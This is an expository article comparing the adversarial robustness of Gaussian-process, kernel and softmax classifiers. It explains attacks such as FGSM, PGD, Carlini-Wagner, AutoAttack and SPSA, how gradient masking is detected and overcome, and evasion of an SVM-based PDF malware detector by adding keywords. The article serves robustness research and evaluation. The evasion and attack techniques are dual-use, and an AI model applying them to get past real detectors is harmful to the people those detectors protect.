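# Adversarial robustness of Gaussian-process and kernel classifiers compared with softmax neural networks

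## How softmax, kernel and Gaussian-process classifiers work, and how they are attacked

A classifier sorts inputs, usually images, into a fixed set of classes. Its adversarial robustness is its ability to classify inputs correctly after someone has deliberately altered them. An attacker can often make a neural network change its label for an image, frequently with high confidence, by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Most of these networks end in a softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities. Kernel and Gaussian-process classifiers compare an input with labelled training examples, and many researchers have expected this to make them harder to fool. Whether it does depends on how each kind of classifier computes a label from pixels and on how strong the attack is.

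### Adversarial examples

Write an image x as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel (or three for each pixel, in colour). A classifier computes a score fₖ(x) for every class k and picks the class with the highest score, written argmaxₖ fₖ(x). Suppose that x belongs to class y and that the classifier gets it right. An adversarial example for x is then a valid image x + δ such that

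‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and argmaxₖ fₖ(x + δ) ≠ y.

Here ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and p specifies the norm used to measure it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three norms in common use. L∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L0 is the number of pixels altered. A budget is hard to interpret without its norm because the same change can have very different sizes under different norms. For example, images in MNIST, a standard test set of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and changing every pixel by 8/255 gives a perturbation of about 0.03 in L∞ but 0.88 in L2.

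*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of such small changes to linearity. If a score is a weighted sum w·x, adding δ changes it by w·δ. The most damaging δ within an L∞ limit of ε moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. For d pixels whose weights have average magnitude m, this shifts the score by εmd, so the shift grows with the number of pixels even though ε stays fixed. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate of a one-layer softmax classifier to 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

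In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters and gradients, while in a black-box attack they can only send queries and see the outputs. Either kind can be targeted, meaning the attacker tries to produce one particular wrong label, or untargeted, meaning any wrong label counts as success.

### The softmax layer

The last layer of a typical network computes one linear score per class, the logit zₖ, from the features that the earlier layers have produced. Softmax then sets

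pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

which gives positive numbers that add up to one. With two classes, the odds of class 1 against class 2 are exp(z₁ − z₂). The difference z₁ − z₂ is linear in the features, so it is zero on a flat boundary and grows in proportion to the distance from that boundary. Suppose that it grows by one for each unit of distance. The probability of the favoured class is then 73% one unit out, 99.3% at five units and 99.995% at ten. Nothing in the formula asks whether any training example lies out there.

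The most common kind of network, built from rectified linear units (ReLU), still behaves this way despite the layers below the softmax. These units pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear inside each. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from there the argument about the flat boundary applies. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the confidence in some class tends to 1 along almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical linear parts in a region. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way of calibrating a softmax, does not prevent this.

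However, the theorem assumes that inputs can move arbitrarily far from the training data. Pixel values are limited to between 0 and 1, so it does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues point out. It applies even less to an attacked image, which by definition lies close to a normal one.

### Kernel machines

A kernel machine keeps its n training examples x₁, …, xₙ and scores a new input by how similar it is to each of them:

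f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

The kernel K scores similarity, and the weight αᵢ, which has one number per class, determines how much similarity to example i counts for or against each class. Every kernel defines a space of functions, which can be searched for the function that best balances fit to the training data against a penalty on the function's size. The representer theorem guarantees that this function is always a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) bases its comparison of kernel machines with neural networks on this theorem.

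Two kernels recur throughout the literature. The Gaussian, or radial basis function (RBF), kernel is exp(−‖x−z‖²/2σ²), and the Laplacian kernel is exp(−‖x−z‖/σ). Both equal 1 when the two inputs coincide and fall towards 0 as the inputs move apart, at a rate set by the length scale σ. The Gaussian kernel is flat near zero distance, so it falls slowly at first, to 0.88 at half a length scale and 0.61 at one, before reaching 0.01 at three. The Laplacian kernel has a kink at zero and falls steeply from the start, to 0.61 at half a length scale and 0.37 at one, but its longer tail leaves it at 0.05 at three length scales. Both belong to the Matérn family, whose smoothness parameter runs from 1/2 for the Laplacian kernel to infinity for the Gaussian.

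What remains is to choose the weights, and the usual methods differ in the loss they minimise.

- Kernel ridge regression uses the square loss, (y − f(x))². Its solution comes from a single linear system, (K + λI)α = Y, where K holds the similarities between all pairs of training examples, Y holds the labels as numbers, and λ is the strength of the penalty.
- The support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), with labels y of −1 and +1. The loss is zero once an example is on the right side with a margin of 1, so many examples end up with a weight of zero. The rest are the support vectors.
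- Kernel logistic regression uses the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), which never quite reaches zero. With more than two classes it becomes the softmax loss of a neural network, applied to kernel scores.

Kernel logistic regression also applies a softmax, so the difference between the two families must lie in the scores that go into it. Far from all training examples, every kernel similarity is close to zero, so every score is too, and the softmax gives every class nearly the same probability. This was already known informally, but Hein and colleagues proved it and gave an explicit distance. Suppose there are ten classes and a Gaussian kernel, and the weights of any two classes differ by at most 100 in total. By their bound, every class then gets a probability between 9% and 11% at any input more than about 3.7 length scales from the nearest training example. Making the weights a hundred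 times larger increases that distance only to 4.8 length scales.

### Gaussian-process classifiers

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The kernel gives the covariances, so similar inputs tend to get similar values. The distribution before any data are observed is called the prior, and it usually has zero mean and the same variance everywhere. A Gaussian-process classifier places this prior on a latent function, an unobserved score that serves as the logit. The training data narrow the prior to a posterior with mean μ(x) and variance v(x) at each input x.

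The formulas are simplest if one treats the labels y as noisy measurements of the latent function, with noise variance λ:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

v(x) = K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

where k(x) lists the similarities between x and the training examples. The mean is exactly the score of kernel ridge regression. The variance starts from its prior value, K(x, x), and loses whatever the nearby data explain. Far from the data k(x) shrinks to zero, both correction terms vanish, and the posterior returns to the prior: mean zero, full variance.

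Class labels are not noisy measurements of a score, and this makes the true posterior non-Gaussian and impossible to write down. Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, work with two standard Gaussian substitutes. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian at the peak of the posterior, and expectation propagation refines a Gaussian stand-in for each example's contribution in turn. Either way the classifier ends up with a mean and a variance at x, and it gets the probability of a class by averaging over the possible scores:

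π(x) = ∫ s(f) N(f | μ(x), v(x)) df.

The function s converts a score to a value between 0 and 1. If s is the cumulative normal curve Φ, the integral equals Φ(μ/√(1+v)). With a mean of 2, the probability is 98% when the variance is 0, 84% when it is 3, and 69% when it is 15.

In this two-class case, the sign of the mean alone decides the label, because the variance, however large, never moves the probability across one half. The variance is what a Gaussian process adds to a kernel machine. It can make a wrong answer less confident but cannot correct it, so if a Gaussian-process classifier keeps its labels under attack, that is because of the mean.

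The inverse in the formulas is also the practical obstacle. K has a row and a column for each of the N training examples, and inverting it takes on the order of N³ operations, so twice the data costs eight times the work. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST the matrix has 3.6 billion entries. Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, put the practical limit of exact inference at a few thousand examples. They get round it with inducing points: a much smaller set of M artificial inputs Z, whose latent values summarise what the data have to say about the function. Training moves these points about and adjusts a distribution q over their latent values so as to maximise

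Σ E_q[log p(y | f(x))] − KL(q(f_Z) ‖ p(f_Z)),

which is a lower bound on the log probability of the training labels. The sum rewards fit to the labels, and the second term, a measure of how far q has strayed from the prior, penalises departures from it. Since the fit is a sum over examples, training can proceed in small batches, and the only matrix to invert has M rows. In exchange, the classifier's sense of where the data lie now passes through M points that the training procedure placed.

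A neural network can also be made less confident far from its training data without a kernel. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) showed that an approximate Gaussian distribution over the weights, even just those of the last layer, stops confidence from approaching 1 there. Confidence can still be high, because the score and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance, and their ratio can level off at a large value. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) therefore adds a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube of the distance, so the standard deviation outgrows the score and the probabilities approach uniform.

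### The attacks

Most attacks use optimisation to search for the change δ within the budget that raises the classifier's loss L the most.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, takes a single step:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

FGSM needs one gradient computation. For logistic regression, which is linear, it finds the worst L∞ perturbation exactly. For nonlinear models, it only estimates that perturbation from the gradient at the original input, so resisting FGSM is weak evidence of robustness.

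Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step at a smaller size η and, after each one, projects the result back into the budget:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓL)).

With an L∞ budget, the projection Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images (CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes). The runs ended at different places but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better. They also used PGD for adversarial training, in which the network learns from the worst perturbation PGD can find for each example instead of from the clean example. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation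 Models* (2025) describes PGD as arguably the most widely used attack of its kind.

The L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner turns the problem round. It has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works, by minimising

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), with g(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ).

The function g falls to zero or below once the target class t has the highest logit. A binary search finds the smallest constant c that still yields a misclassification, a change of variables keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, and setting κ above zero makes the attack look for a more confident misclassification. The result is a distance for each image. Carlini and Wagner tested their attacks on defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and succeeded on every image. The attack needs logits, which have no direct equivalent in a Gaussian process,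 so anyone using it on a Gaussian process must adapt it first.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a package of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One maximises the usual softmax loss, and the other maximises a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the logits. The third attack, FAB, searches for the nearest misclassified point. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four breaks it. The attacks are varied because a model can have adversarial examples even when its gradients are useless to an attacker, which is called gradient masking. Attacks that don't use gradients can expose this, such as Square Attack or the SPSA method that several later studies use.

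Croce and Hein ran the full AutoAttack package on 49 published models that have no random component. They got a lower robustness figure than the original paper in every case but one, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the softmax-loss version of PGD left 89.48% of the test images correctly classified, while the full package left none. It therefore matters which attacks a paper means by "AutoAttack". Yadav and colleagues, for instance, use the name for the softmax-loss component alone.

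These attacks are used to estimate robust accuracy, which at a budget ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted δ. Inputs misclassified without any attack count as errors, so at ε = 0 robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. Researchers cannot check every δ, so they report the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under their attack. This figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A better attack can only lower it, so a high figure may reflect a strong classifier or a weak attack.

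### Pixels, features and confidence

Kernel classifiers might be expected to resist adversarial attacks because their scores depend on an input's distance to known examples. A small change to the input should change the scores little, and a large move into unfamiliar territory should lower the input's similarity to every known example, and so lower the classifier's confidence. Goodfellow and his co-authors described RBF networks as resistant to adversarial perturbation, and blamed the vulnerability of other models on their linear behaviour.

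A kernel classifier that stores one example from each of two classes, a and b, with equal weights gives any input the label of the nearer example. An attacker who starts at a must therefore cover half the distance to b. If every pixel in a and b is either 0 or 1, this takes an L∞ budget of 0.5, twice the ε that defeated the one-layer softmax classifier on the nearly black-and-white digits of MNIST. But real test images do not coincide with stored examples, and real kernel machines sum over thousands of examples with unequal weights, some of them negative. For the Gaussian kernel, a step of L2 length r can change a score by up to 0.61 · (r/σ) · Σ|αᵢ|, a limit that is large when the weights αᵢ are large or the length scale σ is short.

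The fading also gives only limited protection. Suppose the earlier step of 0.88 in L2 leads directly away from a training example. With a length scale of 4, the Gaussian similarity falls only from 1 to 0.98, which does little to lower the classifier's confidence. With a length scale of 0.5, it falls to 0.21. Even then, the label stays the same if the similarities to all classes fade in the same proportion, because the label depends on their relative sizes.

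The kernel described so far compares raw pixels. Such kernels do poorly on complicated images, because Euclidean distance between pixels is a crude measure of how similar two pictures' contents are. Bradshaw and colleagues therefore put the Gaussian process on top of a convolutional network and trained the two together. In this hybrid, called a GPDNN, the kernel compares the features h(x) that the network computes, so distance to the training data means distance between features. The attacker still changes the pixels, and a small change in pixels may become a large change in features. The success of adversarial examples against ordinary networks suggests that it often does. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly argued that distance between network features is a flawed measure of visual similarity if the network can put two images that look identical in different classes.

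The Gaussian process's confidence then depends on where the altered image's features fall. If they are far from all the training examples, the Gaussian process returns to its prior and its confidence is low. If they are among the training examples of another class, the similarities are high and the variance is small, so it predicts the wrong class with high confidence. A result for a kernel on pixels therefore does not carry over to a kernel on learned features, or vice versa.

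Low confidence and a correct label are also separate properties, though papers sometimes claim robustness on the basis of either one. Bradshaw and colleagues credit a model for keeping the right label under larger perturbations or for lowering its confidence when it loses the label. Lower confidence is useful in a system that passes doubtful cases to a person, but robust accuracy doesn't measure it. In a ten-class problem, a wrong class predicted at 12% counts as a failure just as one at 99% does. Blaas and colleagues define separate properties for probabilities and labels. They call a prediction δ-robust in a region around an input if the class probabilities change by at most δ anywhere in it (their δ is a number, not the attacker's perturbation), and safe if the top class never changes. Neither property implies the other. If the top class's probability in a two-class problem falls from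 99% to 60%, the prediction is still safe even though the probability has changed a lot. A fall from 51% to 49% changes the top class although the probability barely moves.

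## How a kernel classifier can hide its gradient, and how that is detected

Most strong attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's loss. Under gradient masking, that gradient is zero or points the wrong way, so the attack fails even when a misclassified image lies well within the perturbation budget. The attack also fails on a robust classifier, but because no such image exists. Distinguishing a masked classifier from a robust one therefore requires a different attack.

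*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the budgets the original papers set. The defences were additions or changes to neural networks, but a kernel classifier can mask its gradient through the shape of its kernel alone.

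### The Gaussian kernel's gradient

The exponent of the Gaussian kernel is −‖x−xᵢ‖²/2σ², and its derivative with respect to x is −(x−xᵢ)/σ². By the chain rule,

∇ₓK(x, xᵢ) = −(x − xᵢ)/σ² · K(x, xᵢ).

This vector points towards the training example xᵢ, the kernel's centre. At distance r from the centre, its length is (r/σ²) · exp(−r²/2σ²). The length is zero at the centre, peaks at 0.61/σ one length scale away, and falls to 0.00002/σ at five length scales and 2×10⁻²¹/σ at ten. A kernel machine's gradient is a weighted sum of these vectors, so it nearly vanishes when the input is far from every training example, or is at a training example with no others nearby.

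A one-dimensional classifier with two centres shows what this does to an attack. Let

f(x) = K(x, 0) − K(x, 4),

with one class where f is positive and the other where it is negative. The two similarities are equal at x = 2 for every σ, so the boundary is always there, and an input at 1.5 is always 0.5 away from misclassification. The gradient is

f′(x) = −(x/σ²) · K(x, 0) + ((x − 4)/σ²) · K(x, 4).

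With σ = 2, the gradient at x = 1.5 is about −0.57. The attacker must increase x to lower the score, and FGSM with a budget of 0.6 moves the input to 2.1 and succeeds. With σ = 0.1, the input is 15 length scales from one centre and 25 from the other, and the gradient is about −2×10⁻⁴⁷. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, which 64-bit arithmetic preserves, so the attack again reaches 2.1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the usual default in deep-learning software, the smallest positive number is about 1.4×10⁻⁴⁵. The gradient therefore rounds to zero, its sign is zero, and FGSM doesn't move the input. The true robustness is the same in all three cases, but the failure of the third attack makes the input appear safe.

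The example assumes that the classifier computes its labels with accurate arithmetic and only the attack runs in 32 bits. If the classifier also ran in 32 bits, rounding would change the classifier as well as the attack. Both similarities would round to zero everywhere between about 1.44 and 2.56, so the label there would depend on how the code breaks ties.

### Sources of masking

Athalye and his co-authors sort gradient masking into three types, according to the design of the defence. Shattered gradients are nonexistent or wrong because of non-differentiable steps or numerical instability. Other gradients are random, or they explode or vanish, typically after a very long chain of computations. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the same list. An ordinary kernel machine classifies without random steps or a long chain of computations, so its gradient problems come from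 numerical limits and the shape of its score function.

Underflow, the rounding of very small numbers to zero, stopped the 32-bit attack. A Gaussian similarity underflows beyond about 14.4 length scales in 32 bits and 38.6 in 64 bits. For the Laplacian kernel the limits are about 104 and 745. Such distances are plausible when the length scale σ is short. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) report in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with another label is a little under 9. If the distance is 9 and σ is 0.5, the nearest example of another class is 18 length scales away and contributes nothing to the gradient in 32 bits. Yadav and colleagues tried length scales as short as 0.05 when they tuned their kernel machines.

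Saturated probabilities mask the gradient one step later, between the scores and the loss. Once the true class's logit leads by about 17, its probability rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. That logit then contributes nothing to the gradient of the softmax loss, and the other classes' contributions shrink with their probabilities. Defensive distillation, the defence that Carlini and Wagner broke, had stopped earlier attacks by making the logits very large. A kernel machine needs large weights to reach a lead of about 17, because no similarity exceeds 1. A two-class Gaussian-process classifier that uses the cumulative normal curve saturates sooner. With zero variance, its probability rounds to 1 at a mean of about 5.4.

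Gradients can also lead an attack away from all the data instead of towards another class. Take the two centres again with σ = 2 and an input at −1, where nothing is close to underflow. The boundary is 3 away, to the right, but the input lies to the left of its own class's centre, and from there the score falls to the left. With a budget of 3.5, PGD ends at −4.5, where the score has fallen from 0.84 to 0.08 but is still positive. It would stay positive however far the attack went, because 0 would remain the nearer centre. Yadav and his co-authors concede that attacks tuned on neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, but they think this unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth loss surfaces. This function is smooth everywhere, yet PGD still fails on it, because the score falls in every direction away from a centre and only some of those directions lead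 to the other class.

Finally, a rapidly oscillating score has steep gradients that predict its changes only over tiny distances. Consider f(x) = 2 − x + 0.1 · cos(100x). The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.1, so the boundary stays near 2. But the ripple's slope reaches 10, compared with 1 for the underlying trend, and at about 47% of inputs an attacker who follows the gradient moves away from the boundary. Random-feature classifiers add up thousands of waves, and Yadav and his co-authors found gradient masking in those that approximate the Laplacian kernel.

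### The warning signs

Athalye and his co-authors list five behaviours that suggest gradient masking, each a case of an attack doing worse than it logically should. Carlini and colleagues included all five in a longer checklist for evaluating defences, which they call "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a black-box attack should never succeed where the best white-box attack fails. If it does, the misclassified image it found proves that the robust accuracy measured by the white-box attack was too high. A hidden gradient may be the cause, but the white-box attack may also have used too few steps or a badly chosen step size. The same reasoning applies to a transfer attack, which uses images made to fool another model. Carlini and his co-authors advise comparing attacks image by image, since an average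 can hide images on which only the black-box attack succeeds. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) made this comparison for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The network kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and only 0.2% of the images fooled it under SPSA but not under PGD. The paper treats this as support, though "far from conclusive", for the view that PGD is close to the best available attack on such a network.

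A black-box attack that clearly beats a gradient-based attack is evidence of a hidden gradient, but failing to beat it is weaker evidence that the gradient is not hidden. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) attacked 25 CIFAR-10 networks, including two published defences called Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, Adversarial Interpolation kept 73.5% accuracy under PGD, which is gradient-based, and 73% under SPSA, which is black-box. Feature Scatter kept 67.5% and 67%. Such small differences would have raised little suspicion, but AutoAttack reduced both networks to 39%, which showed that SPSA had failed along with PGD.

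An iterative attack should lower accuracy more than a single-step attack, and a larger budget should lower it more than a smaller one. If either check fails, the attack has got stuck or contains an error, but the check doesn't measure the model's true robustness. Results can pass one check and fail the other. One of Gomes's networks, trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 16/255, classified 71% of clean images correctly. Under FGSM, which takes a single step, its accuracy rose to 77% at 8/255 and 88.5% at 16/255, when it should have fallen. PGD, which is iterative, reduced it to zero at both budgets, so the network's results passed the first check even though the FGSM accuracies were worthless as a measure of robustness.

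With an unlimited budget, every attack should succeed. An L∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into the same uniform grey, which leaves a classifier no better than guessing. An attack that still falls short without a limit has definitely failed. This check suits kernel classifiers, since an attack that moves into regions with no training data may keep failing at any budget. But an attack that succeeds at a huge budget can still fail at a small one. Unbounded PGD left Adversarial Interpolation with 4% accuracy, which clearly indicated a problem, but it left Feature Scatter with 0%, although PGD had overestimated the robust accuracy of both by roughly 30 points at 8/255.

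The last sign of a hidden gradient is that random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Finding one this way is again conclusive, but in high dimensions, failing to find any is almost no evidence that the gradient is sound. Take a linear score on 784 pixels with weights of equal size, and suppose that reaching the decision boundary takes only half the largest change in score that the budget allows. A gradient attack crosses the boundary in one step, but if every pixel moves up or down by ε at random, fewer than one sample in 10⁴² will cross it. Carlini and his co-authors suggest a few hundred thousand samples for each of about a hundred images, which is enough to detect a badly broken attack.

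### Attacks that get round masking

The right remedy depends on the cause. For saturated probabilities it is to leave the probabilities out and attack the scores. Uesato and his co-authors minimise the margin

m(x) = f_y(x) − maxⱼ≠ᵧ fⱼ(x),

which is negative when the classifier gets the image wrong. For a Gaussian process, the means of the latent functions can take the place of the logits. Margins keep changing after the probabilities have rounded to 0 and 1.

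A margin doesn't help if the similarities themselves underflow. In that case 64-bit arithmetic extends the range, and logarithms remove the limit. Split a two-class score into its positive part P and the size of its negative part N, so that f = P − N. Then log P − log N has the same sign as f, and therefore the same boundary. For the Gaussian kernel its gradient is

(c₊ − c₋)/σ²,

where c₊ is an average of the positively weighted training examples, each counted in proportion to its contribution to P, and c₋ is the same for N. Code can compute these averages from the exponents without ever forming the tiny similarities. In the two-centre example the gradient is (0 − 4)/σ² at every input, or −400 when σ = 0.1. An attack on this quantity moves right from 1.5, where the ordinary gradient underflowed, and also from −1, where it led into empty space. With thousands of training examples the two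 averages shift as the input moves, so the attack can still get stuck, but it no longer stalls because the numbers are small.

Carlini and his co-authors call an attack built around the defence in this way adaptive, and consider such attacks the most important part of an evaluation. Uesato and his co-authors tested a detector that used a separate model of CIFAR-10 images to flag unfamiliar ones. It caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples while wrongly flagging 1% of normal images. When they added a term to the attack's loss that rewarded familiar-looking images, the detector caught none of the resulting adversarial examples.

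Restarting the attack from random points takes less computation and can also overcome gradients that lead the wrong way. From −1 with a budget of 3.5, an attack can start anywhere between −4.5 and 2.5. Starts to the right of about −0.4 lead to the other class, so each random start has a 41% chance of success. Ten starts all fail only about 0.5% of the time. The odds can be far worse for images, which have many more dimensions. Carlini and his co-authors report that at least ten starts have worked well in earlier studies.

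An attacker can also take the gradient from a surrogate, a different model with more useful gradients. The classifier with σ = 2 is a perfect surrogate for the one with σ = 0.1, because they share a boundary and FGSM's step to 2.1 fools both. Athalye and his co-authors use a related method, backward pass differentiable approximation. It computes the output with the real model but computes the gradient with a smoother replacement for the component that hides it. They designed the method mainly for non-differentiable components but note that it also works on differentiable ones, so a kernel with a longer length scale could serve as the replacement.

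Real surrogates are seldom perfect. Carlini and his co-authors recommend using a surrogate that is as similar as possible to the target and trained on the same data, and adversarial examples that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence. Even then, a failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness. Uesato and his co-authors tested a defence that cleans up images before classifying them. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was 75% against adversarial examples made on the undefended classifier, and 0% against examples made by running PGD on the cleaner and the classifier together.

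SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, needs only the model's outputs. It draws m random vectors Δ, each with one entry of +1 or −1 per pixel, and estimates the gradient as

ĝ(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ [L(x + αΔⱼ) − L(x − αΔⱼ)]/(2α) · Δⱼ.

For small α, the fraction is roughly the sum of all the partial derivatives, each multiplied by its entry in Δ. Multiplying this sum by a pixel's entry in Δ gives that pixel's derivative, plus cross terms from the other pixels that average out over many draws. Each draw takes two evaluations of the model, regardless of the number of pixels. The attack then takes projected steps as PGD does. Uesato and his co-authors used it to reduce the accuracy of two defences. Accuracy fell from 15% to 0% on ImageNet for a defence based on image compression, and from 75% to 10% on CIFAR-10 for a defence that moves images towards familiar ones before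 classifying them.

SPSA can reveal a hidden gradient only if its two measurements are far enough apart, a distance set by α. On the rippled score above, α = 0.5 reduces the ripple's contribution to the estimated slope to at most 0.2, so the estimate always has the right sign. With α = 0.001, the ripple contributes almost 10, as it does to the true gradient, and SPSA fails too. Small values of α also fail against underflow and empty space, because SPSA then measures the same local slope that made PGD fail.

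Yadav and his co-authors followed the 2018 and 2019 advice in their 2026 comparison by checking their gradient attacks with SPSA. They set α to half the budget, capped at 0.001, and used 16 random vectors, or 32 for kernel logistic regression. On a 784-pixel image with derivatives of equal size, 16 vectors give the right sign for a pixel only about 56% of the time. Taking many steps can make up for some of this noise, but the check is still better at confirming masking when SPSA outperforms the gradient attack than at ruling it out when SPSA does worse. Gomes used 256 vectors, and SPSA still missed the weaknesses that AutoAttack found.

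Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label, so flat scores and saturated probabilities do not affect them. In the two-centre example, an attacker can start at 4, in the other class, and repeatedly halve the distance to the original input at 1.5. The midpoints 2.75 and 2.125 are in the other class and 1.8125 is not, so three queries place the boundary between 1.8125 and 2.125 for any σ. The Boundary Attack, which Carlini and his co-authors recommend, also starts from a misclassified image. It then moves along the boundary in random steps, keeping those that bring it closer to the original. Its perturbations are often about as small as those of the best white-box attacks, but it needs many more queries.

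### Measuring masking

Uesato and his co-authors measure masking by obscurity, which they define as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that a given attack achieves. If the loss counts errors, obscurity is the measured robust accuracy minus the true one. Obscurity depends on both the classifier and the attack. For the input at 1.5 with σ = 0.1 and a budget of 0.6, it is 1 against 32-bit FGSM and 0 against 64-bit FGSM. The true worst-case loss is usually impossible to compute, but the extra loss that any stronger attack achieves is a lower bound on the obscurity. The image-cleaning defence had an obscurity of 75 percentage points against the transfer attack.

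Gomes looked for measures that don't require a stronger attack. He proposed five, computed from a network's gradients and from standard attacks, and preferred two. The first is the cosine similarity between the perturbations that FGSM and PGD find, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. The second compares successive PGD iterations in the same way. A network adversarially trained with PGD at 8/255 scored 0.72 on the first measure, and the network trained on FGSM examples at 16/255 scored 0.07. However, an ordinary, fully trained network scored 0.06, even though PGD fooled it on every image. A low score therefore shows that one gradient step doesn't reliably predict the direction many steps will take, which can happen without any masking against PGD.

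A high similarity score can also be wrong. From −1 in the two-centre example, FGSM and PGD both move left to −4.5, so their similarity is 1 even though both miss the boundary. Gomes did not test kernel classifiers, and he notes that each architecture needs its own baseline from a model already known to be robust. His paper is a preprint that still contains drafting notes, including one expressing doubt about part of the reasoning. For now, these measures can help identify classifiers that need further testing, but they can't replace a stronger attack.

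## Gradient attacks on support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel

Research on evading classifiers began with spam filters, and until 2013 it covered only linear classifiers and a few others with simple boundaries. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, many researchers had begun to expect that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, presented at a conference in 2013 and posted online in 2017) tested this expectation by using gradient descent to attack support vector machines (SVMs) and neural networks.

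### Evading a malware detector

Biggio and colleagues considered a detector with a score g(x) that is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. Their attacker starts from a malicious input x₀ and makes g(x) as low as possible while staying within a set distance of x₀. The attacker continues past the boundary because the defender could catch inputs close to it by shifting the detection threshold slightly.

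An SVM adds a constant b to its weighted sum of kernel similarities. Far from the training data only b remains, so its sign decides the label there. An attack that drifts into empty space therefore succeeds if b is negative and fails if b is positive. To keep the attack out of such regions, Biggio and his co-authors had it minimise

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h),

where the sum runs over n legitimate examples. The second term estimates how densely legitimate examples surround x. It pulls the attack towards them even where g is flat, and λ sets the strength of the pull. They called it the mimicry term.

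The 2013 paper first demonstrated the attack by turning a handwritten 3 into a 7. Without the mimicry term, the altered digit fooled the classifier but barely resembled a 7; adding the term made it look like a mixture of the two digits. *Wild Patterns* describes these images as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear algorithms, but the 2013 paper reports using a linear SVM.

The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, which the detectors classified by how often each of about 100 keywords occurred. Removing content can break a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 of them. Biggio and his co-authors set each detector's threshold to flag 0.5% of harmless files and measured how many malicious files it missed. With plain gradient descent, adding 5 to 10 keywords evaded the linear SVM almost every time. The Gaussian SVM was harder to evade,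 and the neural network appeared much more robust than either.

The neural network's advantage came largely from saturation. Its sigmoid output, which maps the score to between 0 and 1, was nearly flat where the network was confident, so for many malicious files the descent stopped almost immediately. The mimicry term gave the descent a direction again and made evasion much more successful. It also significantly raised the success rate against a Gaussian SVM with a short length scale, but lowered it against the linear SVM, whose gradient already pointed in the right direction. Plain descent had therefore made both nonlinear classifiers look more robust than they were, especially the neural network.

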